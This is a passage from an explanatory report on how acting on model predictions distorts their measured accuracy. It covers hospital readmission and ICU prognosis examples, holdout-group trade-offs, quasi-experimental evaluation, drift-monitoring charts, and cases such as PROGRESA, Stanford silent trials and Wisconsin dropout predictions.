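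The radiotherapy centre belongs in the top row and the readmission hospital in the bottom one. The third row shows that a falling AUC is not always good news. Suppose another hospital of the same size visits every patient, and its readmission rates are 20% in the high-risk group and 10% in the rest. If it stops visiting its 8,000 low-risk patients and their rate rises to 15%, there are 400 more readmissions, and the AUC falls from 0.58 to 0.53.

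The table applies only if the model uses a single feature with two possible values, such as fast or slow growth, the earlier policy treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. The invented readmission hospital meets these conditions, but most real models use many features, and most real doctors were already treating some patients and not others. An AUC can also fall simply because a model works badly on new patients. For these reasons, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation, and they recommend randomised trials for new models.

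They also ran numerical experiments, varying the strength of the treatment and of the feature within ranges they considered reasonable. Even among treatments that help on average, they found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. This did not require extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the two groups. It also happened with treatments that help one group and hurt the other, where their proof doesn't establish which way the AUC will move. But the experiments kept the single two-valued feature and the all-or-nothing earlier policy, so they can't show how common the problem is in real hospitals.

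### What calibration reveals

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a theorem about a model that was calibrated on the old records and is then used to treat one group and not the other. The model stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect.

The change in a group's outcome rate equals the change in the share of the group that gets treated, multiplied by the effect of the treatment. For the hospital's flagged patients, this is (1 − 0) × (20% − 30%), or minus ten percentage points. The model's forecast equals the old rate, so it can match the new rate only if this change is zero. If the model stays calibrated after deployment, then using it has not changed patients' outcome rates.

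Checking calibration would have exposed the problem at the radiotherapy centre, where the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination. Even if the centre noticed the discrepancy, it might attribute it to drift and update the model. The new version would correctly predict 20% survival for these patients. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71, while the centre went on withholding a treatment that works. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to a model that was also calibrated before the rule changed anyone's treatment.

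When the theorem's assumptions don't hold, a model can also stay calibrated while its rule has a large effect on outcomes. If a harsh winter raised the flagged patients' risk of readmission to 45% and the nurses' follow-up cut it by a third, 30% would be readmitted, as forecast, even though the nurses had prevented 300 readmissions. Calibration, the AUC and the test with random predictions would also fail to detect the effects of a programme that helped half of the flagged patients and harmed the other half equally.

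### Forecasts that lead doctors to stop treatment

The most serious version of this problem can arise in intensive care, because doctors there sometimes withhold treatment from patients they expect to die. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs or heart. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it and dies. After several years of such deaths, the hospital retrains the model, which now puts the chance of survival for such patients at 0%. ECMO might have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital could not find out because it does not offer them the treatment.

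This example is hypothetical. The nearest observed cases come from brain haemorrhage, where doctors have long used the *ICH score*, which adds up points for age, level of consciousness, and the size and location of the bleeding. *Severity assessment in maximally treated ICH patients* (Sembill, Gerner and colleagues, 2017) reports on 583 patients at a German hospital. Doctors withheld or withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 112 of them within a day, and all 112 died. The score predicted short-term deaths with an AUC of 0.80 across all patients, but only 0.67 among the 471 who received full treatment. It predicted whose treatment doctors would limit (0.88) better than it predicted deaths.

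The score predicts that 97% of patients with a score of 4 or more will die, but only 42% of the fully treated patients in that group died. The fully treated patients may have been less ill in ways the score doesn't capture, so Sembill and colleagues matched 69 of the patients whose treatment doctors had limited with fully treated patients who had similar recorded characteristics. Of the matched patients who were fully treated, 35 survived. Matching can't account for anything the records leave out. Some of the gap in AUC also arises because the fully treated patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

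*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients at five American hospitals. Their doctors planned to give them full care for at least five days. The ICH score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but 20% did. After 90 days, 27% had died, 21% were bedridden and needed constant help, and 30% could at least walk without another person's help. The difference between predicted and actual deaths may be partly because the study left out 148 patients with early orders not to resuscitate, who were older and less conscious, and partly because care has improved since the score was developed. The paper *The intracerebral hemorrhage score* supports the second explanation. It found that 71% of patients with a score of 4 died, well below the predicted 97%, although doctors had withdrawn care from more than half of all the patients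 who died.

After a cardiac arrest, doctors face a similar decision about patients in a coma. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients who had died after doctors withdrew or may have limited life support. In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 16%, all the experts who reviewed the case thought so. Nobody can check these opinions, and the experts knew that the patients had died. The 1% threshold is also low, and at least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 14% of cases.

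Some pessimistic forecasts are right, however, and acting on them changes only how and when the patient dies. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports on patients whose doctors kept them on life support despite poor test results, usually after observing them for at least a week. None of these patients made an unexpected late recovery.

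These studies all concern doctors' own judgement, sometimes informed by a simple score. They make it plausible that pessimistic forecasts cause some deaths that later appear to confirm them, but they don't show how many additional deaths a deployed model would cause.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

When doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the death seems to confirm even a mistaken forecast, as in the intensive-care simulation. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that new tests for coma patients can inherit these hidden errors, because researchers judge the tests against the same deaths. Keeping the treating doctors from seeing the results of a test under study would help, but only 9 of 73 studies in one review reported doing so. Continuing treatment just to check a forecast is ethically difficult, because if the forecast is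 right, the patient may survive in the condition the family wanted to avoid.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes such cases as "errors without error signals" and gives an invented example with two police captains. An unnoticed software bug makes a city's crime forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record extra crime, so the forecasts seem to work. The other captain changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many, and after a month she sees that the forecasts were useless and has a reason to look for the fault. The first captain has a reason to trust the software more, and this growing trust is itself a feedback loop that doesn't require retraining.

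Self-fulfilling predictions also make it hard to hold anyone responsible. If a credit score causes a borrower to default, the analysts can say they only forecast the default, and the lender can say it only acted on the forecast. Both treat the risk as a fact about the borrower that they had no part in creating. The problem gets worse when a company separates the people who build its models from the managers who use them, as an article in *Harvard Business Review* recommended.

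Self-defeating forecasts at least produce a visible error, but people can misread it. The hospital's managers might see the lower AUC, decide the model had failed, and cancel a programme that was preventing 200 readmissions a year.

### Do overrides break the loop?

Doctors and nurses can stop a forecast from fulfilling itself by not acting on it, but if they overrule it only occasionally, they reduce the harm without making it easier to see. If doctors at the radiotherapy centre ignored the new rule for half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, chosen at random, there would be 100 extra deaths instead of 200, and the AUC would still rise from 0.60 to 0.65. If nurses at the readmission hospital skipped half of the visits, they would prevent only 100 readmissions, but the model would look better because they had ignored it, with an AUC of 0.61 instead of 0.58.

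Overrides also protect patients only if staff recognise when the score is too pessimistic. *Burying our mistakes* cites research suggesting that physicians tend to be too pessimistic about patients with brain injuries, and says that expecting severe disability is one of the strongest predictors of a decision to limit treatment. A doctor who already expects a poor outcome has no reason to overrule a model that predicts one. Even a sceptical doctor may come to trust the model more after seeing its gloomy forecasts repeatedly come true.

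The best argument for overrides is that they create evidence. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, finds that physicians and institutions differ in how much weight they give a poor prognosis when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Some patients therefore get full treatment when similar patients would not, and their recoveries can reveal a forecast's mistakes. The comparison is fair only if doctors did not choose those patients because of unrecorded signs of recovery.

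## How can monitoring measure the real effect?

A fair comparison needs patients who went without follow-up for reasons unrelated to their health. Doctors' overrides rarely provide such patients, but a lottery does. Before holding a lottery, the hospital has to decide what to measure, because three quantities are easy to confuse.

The model looks inaccurate when compared with the outcomes that occurred, but it would have been accurate if nobody had acted on its predictions. The system's effect on outcomes, which is a separate measure, is 200 fewer readmissions a year. To decide whether the model is out of date, the hospital needs to know how accurate it would have been without follow-up, and to decide whether to keep paying for the nurses, it needs to know the system's effect.

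*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* calls this last quantity the *deployment effect*. It also defines a *retraining effect*, the difference in average outcomes between an updated model and the one it replaces. When the hospital retrained on its own results and follow-up stopped, the retraining effect was 200 extra readmissions. Analysts can't work out either effect from ordinary records unless they randomise the use of the system or measure the variables through which it affects outcomes. A log of visits might be enough if the flags affect patients only through visits, and if some flagged patients received no visit for reasons the log records.

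### Before and after

The easiest evaluation compares the year before deployment with the year after, but it doesn't reliably identify any of the three quantities. If the forecast error grows from zero to ten points, the nurses may have prevented readmissions, or the patients may have become healthier and the model outdated. A fall in readmissions has the same two possible explanations. Hospitals also tend to launch programmes after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without the programme.

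Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, has evaluated one programme using both kinds of comparison. From May to December 2022, it randomly assigned 9,959 low-risk patients at 19 hospitals in northern California to usual care or to its Transitions Program. Staff in the programme review medication, arrange a follow-up appointment and phone the patient every week for 30 days. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) report that 7.7% of patients in the programme were readmitted, compared with 8.2% of those receiving usual care, a difference that could be due to chance.

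*Causal ML guides lower risk care outreach*, a trade article, reports the ratio of actual readmissions to those predicted by a model among comparable patients. The ratio was 0.97 in the three years before the trial, 0.79 during it and 0.81 in the six months afterwards. Comparing the ratios before and during the trial suggests that the programme reduced readmissions by about 19%, while the lottery suggests about 6%. The trial was too small to be conclusive, but the earlier period included the worst of the Covid pandemic, which is reason enough to distrust the larger figure.

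### What a holdout group costs

A *holdout group* consists of cases that an organisation randomly leaves out of the new rule in order to observe outcomes without it. Suppose the hospital draws lots among its 2,000 flagged patients and leaves out 200. It should expect 60 of them to come back (30%) and 360 of the other 1,800 (20%). The margin of error on the ten-point difference, at the usual 95% level, is

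1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/1,800) = 6.6 percentage points

A measured effect of ten points would therefore be consistent with a true effect anywhere from 3.4 to 16.6. The 200 patients each miss a ten-point reduction in risk, so the expected cost is 20 readmissions. A larger holdout gives a more precise answer at a higher cost:

| Patients held out | Margin of error, in points | Range consistent with a measured effect of 10 | Expected extra readmissions |
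|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.8 to 19.2 | 10 |
| 200 | 6.6 | 3.4 to 16.6 | 20 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 5.5 to 14.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 6.2 to 13.8 | 100 |

With 200 patients held out, more than 90% of the statistical uncertainty comes from the holdout group, so visiting more patients would barely improve the estimate. Holding out 200 patients a year for three years would help more. It would shrink the margin to 3.8 points and lead to 60 extra readmissions, compared with 100 if the hospital held out 1,000 patients in a single year. The slower plan depends on the effect staying the same for three years. It would also leave the hospital in doubt for longer if follow-up is weaker than the pilot suggested. If the true effect were five points, holding out 200 patients for one year would give a margin of 6.7 points, and the hospital probably couldn't distinguish the effect from zero.

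The hospital can also retrain the model on the same holdout patients. Because they received no follow-up, the retrained model would still score similar patients at about 30%, and the hospital would avoid switching follow-up on and off. But with only 200 patients, the holdout's readmission rate would be 25% or lower by chance alone in about 7% of years, and the retrained model would then stop flagging anyone.

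Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large a holdout should be when its purpose is retraining. Let N be the number of people, n the number held out, k₁ the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

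A bigger holdout leaves more people without a score but gives everyone else a better one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this trade-off to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 400,000 pregnancies over five years and use synthetic data resembling those behind a real risk score. The best holdout is about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia across the whole population. A different estimation method gives 13,300 women and almost the same number of cases, so the exact size matters little. If the model's squared error is inversely proportional to the holdout's size, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a country with four times as many pregnancies needs a holdout only twice as large.

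### When a holdout measures the wrong thing

Random selection makes the two groups alike at the start, but the rule can still affect the held-out patients indirectly. Staff who see hundreds of flags may learn which patients the model tends to pick, then treat similar unflagged patients the same way. If the nurses visited a fifth of the held-out patients on their own initiative, 28% of that group would come back instead of 30%, and the measured effect would be eight points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem for retraining, because a lasting change in staff habits is another kind of drift. But the change hides part of the benefit from a hospital that wants to know what its software achieves. One remedy is to have separate staff look after the held-out patients, for instance by randomly selecting wards or hospitals instead of patients.

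Randomizing whole hospitals also helps with displacement. If follow-up visits take nurses away from the held-out patients, follow-up looks better than it is. But patients in one hospital resemble each other and share the same staff and conditions, such as a bad winter, so 1,000 patients in two hospitals provide much less information about the effect than 1,000 patients randomized individually.

Shared training data can also distort a comparison, as in the video platform's A/B test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this problem *symbiosis bias* and mentions a two-phase experiment in which the algorithms share data only in the first phase. In a simulation in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), an old recommender uses one fact about each user and a new one uses two. If both train on a common log, the old one learns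 partly from recommendations that depended on a fact it doesn't use, so it misjudges what works and its click rate falls. When a platform switches from one recommender to the other and trains only on the previous day's data, the problem disappears within about a day. In an A/B test it persists because the log keeps mixing data from both, and the new recommender's advantage looks larger than it is. Separate logs fix this but leave each recommender with less training data, as on the video platform.

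### When withholding is wrong

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, consider holdouts in which doctors don't see a patient's score but can still offer every treatment. Such a holdout is milder than the invented hospital's would be, because patients there can get a visit only if they are flagged. Even so, they see a conflict between the current patient, who would benefit from an accurate score, and all later patients, who need the model to stay accurate.

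If scores are withheld only from patients who consent, those volunteers will differ from other patients, and a model trained on them would serve under-represented groups worse. Withholding scores at randomly chosen hospitals treats everyone in the same hospital alike, but it makes care depend on where people live. In the UK, researchers don't necessarily need patients' consent to train a model on health records, and doctors don't need it to use one. Chislett and colleagues think that deliberately withholding a score may be different, because it serves the population and not the patient. They doubt that even consent would justify withholding a score if doing so could cause serious harm.

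Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that avoiding a holdout is often less ethical than using one, because an outdated or wrongly retrained score then harms everyone who relies on it. They accept that this reasoning fails where it is intolerable for even one person to go without a score. The law can also rule out a holdout, for example if a regulator requires a company to act on every case its system flags.

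Whether it is acceptable to withhold the action from some patients depends largely on how sure we are that it helps. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports on 840 patients in Singapore with repeated recent readmissions, half of whom were randomly assigned to close follow-up after discharge. Those who received it were more satisfied with their care, but the programme did not significantly reduce their readmissions. Well-meant programmes can even do harm. In the trial described in *Effect of Implementing Discharge Readiness Assessment in Adult Medical-Surgical Units*, nurses formally assessed whether patients were ready to go home. On units that already had few readmissions, one version of the assessment raised the readmission rate by 2.6 percentage points. If the hospital's follow-up had a similar effect, the held-out patients would be better off without it.

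The hypothetical hospital's pilot suggests a ten-point benefit, which makes a large holdout hard to defend. A shortage of nurses would make a holdout easier to defend. If the hospital can staff only 1,800 visits, 200 flagged patients will miss out regardless, and choosing them by lottery creates a holdout without withholding visits from any more patients.

### Comparisons without a permanent holdout

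An organisation that intends to treat everyone can still randomise the starting dates. Suppose the hospital has four wards, each with 500 flagged patients a year, and starts follow-up in one ward in January and in another every three months, in random order. Until October, analysts can compare the wards that have follow-up with those still waiting. Over the year, 750 patients receive no follow-up, which is expected to lead to 75 additional readmissions, although many of these would happen anyway if the hospital had to recruit its nurses gradually. Four wards are too few for a precise estimate, and analysts must allow for changes over time because more wards have follow-up in autumn than in spring.

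*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviews hospital deployments evaluated by before-and-after comparison and by staggered trial. At the University of California, San Diego, sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower in the five months after a prediction model went live than in the two years before. A staggered trial of a digital early warning score on hospital wards found no change in deaths, admissions to intensive care or length of stay. These are different systems, so the evaluation method may not explain the different results. But the before-and-after study can't separate the model's effect from that of other improvements in the same period, such as efforts to treat sepsis faster.

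*Regression discontinuity* measures an effect without a lottery by comparing people just above and just below a threshold, such as the one between "low risk" and "high risk" labels. If a hospital visits everyone above a 25% risk, a jump in outcomes at that threshold measures the effect of a visit. The method fails if staff can manipulate scores, for instance by adding a diagnosis to move a patient they are worried about above the threshold. It also measures the effect only near the threshold, so the effect on patients at 60% risk remains uncertain.

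Before its 2022 trial, Kaiser Permanente had used this same threshold to enrol higher-risk patients in the Transitions Program. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, by Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, covers about 1.5 million admissions to 21 hospitals from 2010 to 2018. Near the threshold, enrolment was associated with a drop in readmissions of 2.7 percentage points. A second method, *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in an eligible group with the change in an ineligible one, gave a drop of 2.5 points. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods rest on different assumptions. The estimates for deaths differed, with a drop of 0.7 points near the threshold, barely distinguishable from chance, and no drop among enrolled patients as a whole.

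These figures describe the effect of enrolment, but case managers reached only 35.7% of patients, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Calling patients after a hospital stay gets results*. If the programme did nothing for the rest, and case managers reached the same share of patients near the threshold, the effect on patients who took part was about 2.7/0.357, or 7.6 points.

Regression discontinuity usually assumes a fixed model and threshold. When a hospital updates either one using earlier patients' results, one patient's care influences who gets treated later. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) proposes calculating the score each patient would have received under every earlier version of the model and threshold, then comparing patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. A hospital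 can do this only if it has kept its old models. The paper tests the method on a simulated heart-disease programme that had room for 30% of patients. The threshold began at 10%, changed after every 100 patients from the 400th onward, and settled near 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive appointment by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7.

Where withholding is impossible and no threshold exists, an organisation can randomise *encouragement*. All patients remain eligible for a visit, but software reminds the nurses about a random half of them. Suppose nurses visit 80% of the patients with a reminder and 40% of those without, and a visit lowers the risk of readmission from 30% to 20%. Readmission rates will then be 22% and 26%. The reminder raises visits by 40 percentage points and lowers readmissions by four, so visits prevent 4/0.4 =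 10 readmissions per 100 patients visited. This estimate applies to patients whose visit depended on the reminder, and it is valid only if the reminder affects readmissions solely by prompting visits. With 1,000 patients in each half, its margin of error is 9.3 points, about two and a half times that of a holdout of the same size.

### Adding up small deviations

All these methods take months or years to produce an estimate. A hospital also wants to know promptly if its model has stopped working. Many industries use a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) *chart* for this purpose. The chart adds up the deviations from the model's predictions and raises an alarm when the total crosses a *control limit*.

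Suppose the hospital keeps such a chart for its held-out patients, whose forecast risk is 30%, and wants to ignore deviations of up to five points. After each patient, the new total is

C_new = max(0, C_old + y − 0.30 − 0.05)

where y is 1 if the patient comes back and 0 otherwise. A readmission adds 0.65 and any other outcome subtracts 0.35, but the total never drops below zero. While the risk stays at 30%, the total falls by 0.05 per patient on average, so it hovers near zero. If 45 of the next 100 patients come back, it rises by at least 10. A persistent small change therefore accumulates until it is visible, where a monthly average might dismiss it as noise each time.

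The chart is useless if the hospital keeps it for the patients who get follow-up visits, because the total would fall by 0.15 per patient. If the risk without follow-up then rose to 40% and follow-up still cut it by a third, 26.7% of the visited patients would come back. That is still below the forecast, so the chart would stay near zero even though the model had become badly wrong.

Without a holdout, one option is to monitor the patients whom staff chose not to treat. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work if the monitoring chart checks calibration at each level of predicted risk instead of an overall measure such as the AUC. It also requires either that the score and other recorded facts account for everything linking the choice of treatment to the patient's risk, or that the bias from unrecorded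 reasons stays constant. For example, if nurses always skip the healthier patients, the unvisited patients might return at a rate of 26% instead of 30%, but a later rise to 31% would still show a five-point increase in risk.

Such monitoring is slower when staff trust the model, because staff who follow every flag leave few high-risk patients untreated to observe. The invented hospital would have none. Feng and colleagues tried their chart on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the Covid pandemic for a version of the model that was not updated, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

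### Which chart notices first?

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare several charts for a readmission model much like the hospital's. It predicts each patient's risk of an unplanned return within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment, and a clinician then decides whether to schedule one. The charts check one of three criteria, in increasing order of strictness:

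- Among patients whom the model expects to come back under a given choice, enough would do so, and among those it expects to stay out, enough would stay out. These shares are the positive and negative predictive values.
- The same holds within each of several groups named in advance.
- The model is not overconfident for any kind of patient, meaning that no predicted risk is more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance.

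Each criterion can use observational data, where clinicians choose treatments freely, or randomised data, where treatments are assigned at random with known probabilities. The first two criteria need *inverse-propensity weighting*, which divides by the probability of treatment, as analysts do when they evaluate a new rule from old decisions. With observational data, the hospital must first spend time learning these probabilities, and the weights become extreme if clinicians nearly always follow the model. The overconfidence criterion needs no weights because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received. With observational data, however, it assumes that clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their choices.

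In the simulation, patients arrive one at a time. At the 500th patient, the true risks suddenly move 10 or 20 percentage points towards the middle, which makes the model's confident predictions wrong more often. The shift affects either outcomes with an appointment or outcomes without one, and it covers all patients, a group that the charts track, or a group that only partly matches a tracked group, giving twelve scenarios in total. Feng and colleagues set every chart to give a false alarm at most 10% of the time over 4,000 patients, and added a naive chart that ignores the influence of treatment.

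Among the charts that accounted for treatment, those checking for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the shift, and their advantage tended to grow when the shift was small or affected few patients. The ranking of the other two criteria depended on how widespread the shift was and whether it fell within a group that the chart tracked.

The naive chart was the fastest to signal when the shift affected everyone, but among the slowest in other scenarios. It was fast in the first case because clinicians' responses to the model had already lowered the model's apparent positive predictive value before anything went wrong, so a small further drop was enough to trigger an alarm. A hospital that relied on this chart would sometimes investigate false alarms and miss real faults.

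Randomised data helped only when the shift affected patients who got an appointment, and slowed detection when it affected patients without one. Randomisation gave more patients appointments than clinicians did, so it produced more evidence about patients with an appointment and less about those without. It made the most difference to the criteria based on predictive values, because it kept the weights from becoming extreme. It made hardly any difference to the overconfidence criterion.

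Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence with observational data is a reasonable choice for this model, and the hospital would not need to run a lottery. But an alarm would be hard to interpret, because it may come from one small group of patients or from a flaw that the model had from the start. All of these charts track the model's accuracy with the influence of treatment removed, not whether patients are better off. The researchers note that measuring the overall effect on patients would need a different kind of randomisation.

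An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which is meant to distinguish drift caused by the model itself from drift with an outside cause.

### Reusing a trial for the next model

Developers have often replaced a model by the time its trial ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) shows how to use the old trial to bound outcomes under the new model. Suppose the trial tested a model that reads scans for 1,000 patients, and the new model would have given the same reading for 900 of them. Of those 900, 90 did badly. If the same reading leads to the same outcome, those 90 would also have done badly under the new model. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other 100 patients, so the total number of bad outcomes under the new model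 is between 90 and 190.

The paper adds the assumption that patients do no worse with a correct prediction than with an incorrect one. Suppose later tests show that the new model was right and the old one wrong for 80 of the 100 patients, and that 20 of those 80 did badly in the trial. At most 20 of the 80 would then do badly with the new model, so the upper limit falls from 190 to 130. The framework behind the paper also allows outcomes to differ when two models agree, which widens the range again. The assumption could fail, for example if a correct diagnosis leads to a harmful operation. A range like this can show that an update is safe enough to try, but a new comparison is still needed when the two models often disagree.

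### What organisations do in practice

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Teams in six of the groups tracked the distribution of their model's predictions, which can reveal a broken data feed but not whether the decisions do any good. Teams in only four groups tracked outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. One participant said it was hard to attribute a change in business results to a change in the model, because the effects were small and everything else kept changing.

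Participants in three groups said that, as at the hospital, their own interventions hid the outcomes they needed to check the model. Two groups had teams that kept holdouts, which one participant called "control traffic", where the system makes predictions but nobody acts on them. In two other groups, regulations and business risk ruled this out. One of those teams instead asked affected customers whether the intervention had been appropriate, which takes fewer resources but relies on people's opinion of what would have happened otherwise. Teams also put off experiments because developing models seemed more urgent. Participants were recruited through LinkedIn, online communities and the researchers' own contacts, so the counts show which obstacles exist but not how common they are.

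Monitoring seems no better in medicine, though the stakes are higher. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Amusa and colleagues found that few of the papers on deployed hospital models described any continuing monitoring.

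## How closely have advance predictions matched later results?

Few organisations publish both a forecast and a later measurement of the same quantity. Some forecasts, such as the simulated ones for Swiss job seekers, have no later measurement. Better evidence comes from a school subsidy, a set of hospital models, a dropout warning system and two episodes at an AI company.

### School subsidies in rural Mexico

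In 1997 Mexico launched PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. The payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income. A lottery assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) fitted a model to families who had received no money, used it to predict the payments' effects, and compared the predictions with what happened in the programme villages.

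School attendance had no direct cost for these families, so the data contained no examples of parents responding to a change in price. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. A child in school gives up potential wages, which varied with the child's age and the distance to the nearest city. A payment for attendance replaces part of the lost wage, so families' response to wages suggests how they would respond to the payment. In the model, parents consider later years when they decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child will study, work or stay at home.

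For children aged 12 to 15 in the programme villages, the predicted attendance rates in 1998 were within one percentage point of the actual rates, which were about 75% for both sexes. The predictions were less accurate for narrower age groups. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, the model predicted that 51.3% of girls and 65.6% of boys would attend, and 57.3% and 61.2% did. These groups contained only 78 girls and 121 boys, so chance alone would typically produce errors of about this size. The largest errors were for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, whose attendance the model overestimated by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 points for boys.

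The forecasts of the programme's effect were less consistently accurate. For girls aged 12 to 15 in the programme villages, the model predicted a rise in attendance of 10.1 points, and the experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on the comparison. The model predicted a similar rise for boys, but the experiment found smaller ones that were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Todd and Wolpin had limited their analysis to families without land. When they included landowners, the experimental effect for boys was larger and close to that for girls, so excluding landowners may explain part of the error. Predicting attendance with the payments accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of the effect, which also depends on attendance without them. The model underestimated attendance without the payments by a few points for this age group.

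The experiment tested only one schedule of payments, but the model can estimate the effects of others. It predicts that paying only from sixth grade onwards, and raising each payment by 43% to keep the cost per family the same, would increase the gain in schooling by about 25%. The experiment can't confirm this because no village had that schedule. Forecasts over longer periods are also less reliable. When Todd and Wolpin predicted attendance without the programme using only couples' circumstances at marriage, the predicted rates for 12- to 15-year-olds were 6 to 10 percentage points too low, compared with errors of 0 to 5 points for forecasts one year ahead.

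Todd and Wolpin made their forecast several years after the payments began. They didn't use the treated families' results to fit the model, but readers have to trust that those results didn't influence its design. Earlier tests of forward-looking models had mixed results. In one that Todd and Wolpin cite, the model predicted retirements after a firm offered older workers a bonus to leave, and was more accurate than a simpler statistical model. In another, the model predicted young men's occupations, and was more accurate than a simpler model for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar jobs.

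### Twelve hospital models that nobody saw

A *silent trial* runs a model on live data without showing anyone its predictions. The trial can reveal errors in the forecast of the model's accuracy before any feedback loop starts. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe a system for running such trials at Stanford's hospitals and use it to test 12 models. Each model predicts whether one laboratory result, such as a patient's sodium level, will be abnormal. The researchers trained the models on records from 2015 to 2021. In January and February 2023, each model made a prediction whenever a clinician signed an order for that model's test.

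All 12 models had a lower AUC in the silent trial than on the old records, by an average of 0.047. The calcium model's AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, while the sodium model's fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The potassium model's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.60, losing about 40% of its advantage over chance, although its original score came from a small sample and was uncertain.

Corbin and colleagues suggest several causes. Patients and practices may have changed since the training data ended. In the magnesium group, for instance, the average age was 62 in the trial and 53 in the old records. Some information dated before a test order in the research database may not have been available to the live system in time. The two data sources also label some items differently, and the researchers' translation between them was imperfect. The models did better for patients with more information, which fits the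 second and third explanations.

The AUC of the readmission hospital's model dropped from 0.63 to 0.58 because its nurses prevented readmissions. The Stanford models lost about as much in a silent trial, when nobody acted on their predictions. A hospital that compares a test on old records with its results after launch therefore can't distinguish a successful programme from a faulty data feed. If a silent trial had also given 0.63, the readmission hospital could at least have ruled out faults already present before launch. The computing for Stanford's trial cost less than $300, although Stanford also needed engineers and data scientists to run the system.

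Feedback would come later, once clinicians began acting on the models' advice. The models are meant to discourage tests whose results are easy to predict. If clinicians took that advice, those results would disappear from the records, leaving tests whose results are harder to predict. The models' intended effect would therefore lower the measured AUC further.

### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

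Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has run a system that estimates each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labels pupils as low, moderate or high risk and recommends that schools help the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. About 97% of those labelled low risk did, as did 83% of the moderate group and just under 70% of the high-risk group.

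The system's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.86 in an earlier study by its developer. Effective help for high-risk pupils would lower the AUC, but so would ordinary problems like those at Stanford, and the Wisconsin study doesn't establish which was responsible. The predicted probabilities of graduating were far too low. Among White pupils with a score of about 35%, roughly 80% graduated. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores closer to 60%. The system ranked pupils well overall, but schools that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped White pupils before non-White pupils with the same real risk.

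To estimate whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity at each line between two labels. The estimates cover districts that logged on to the system at least once a year:

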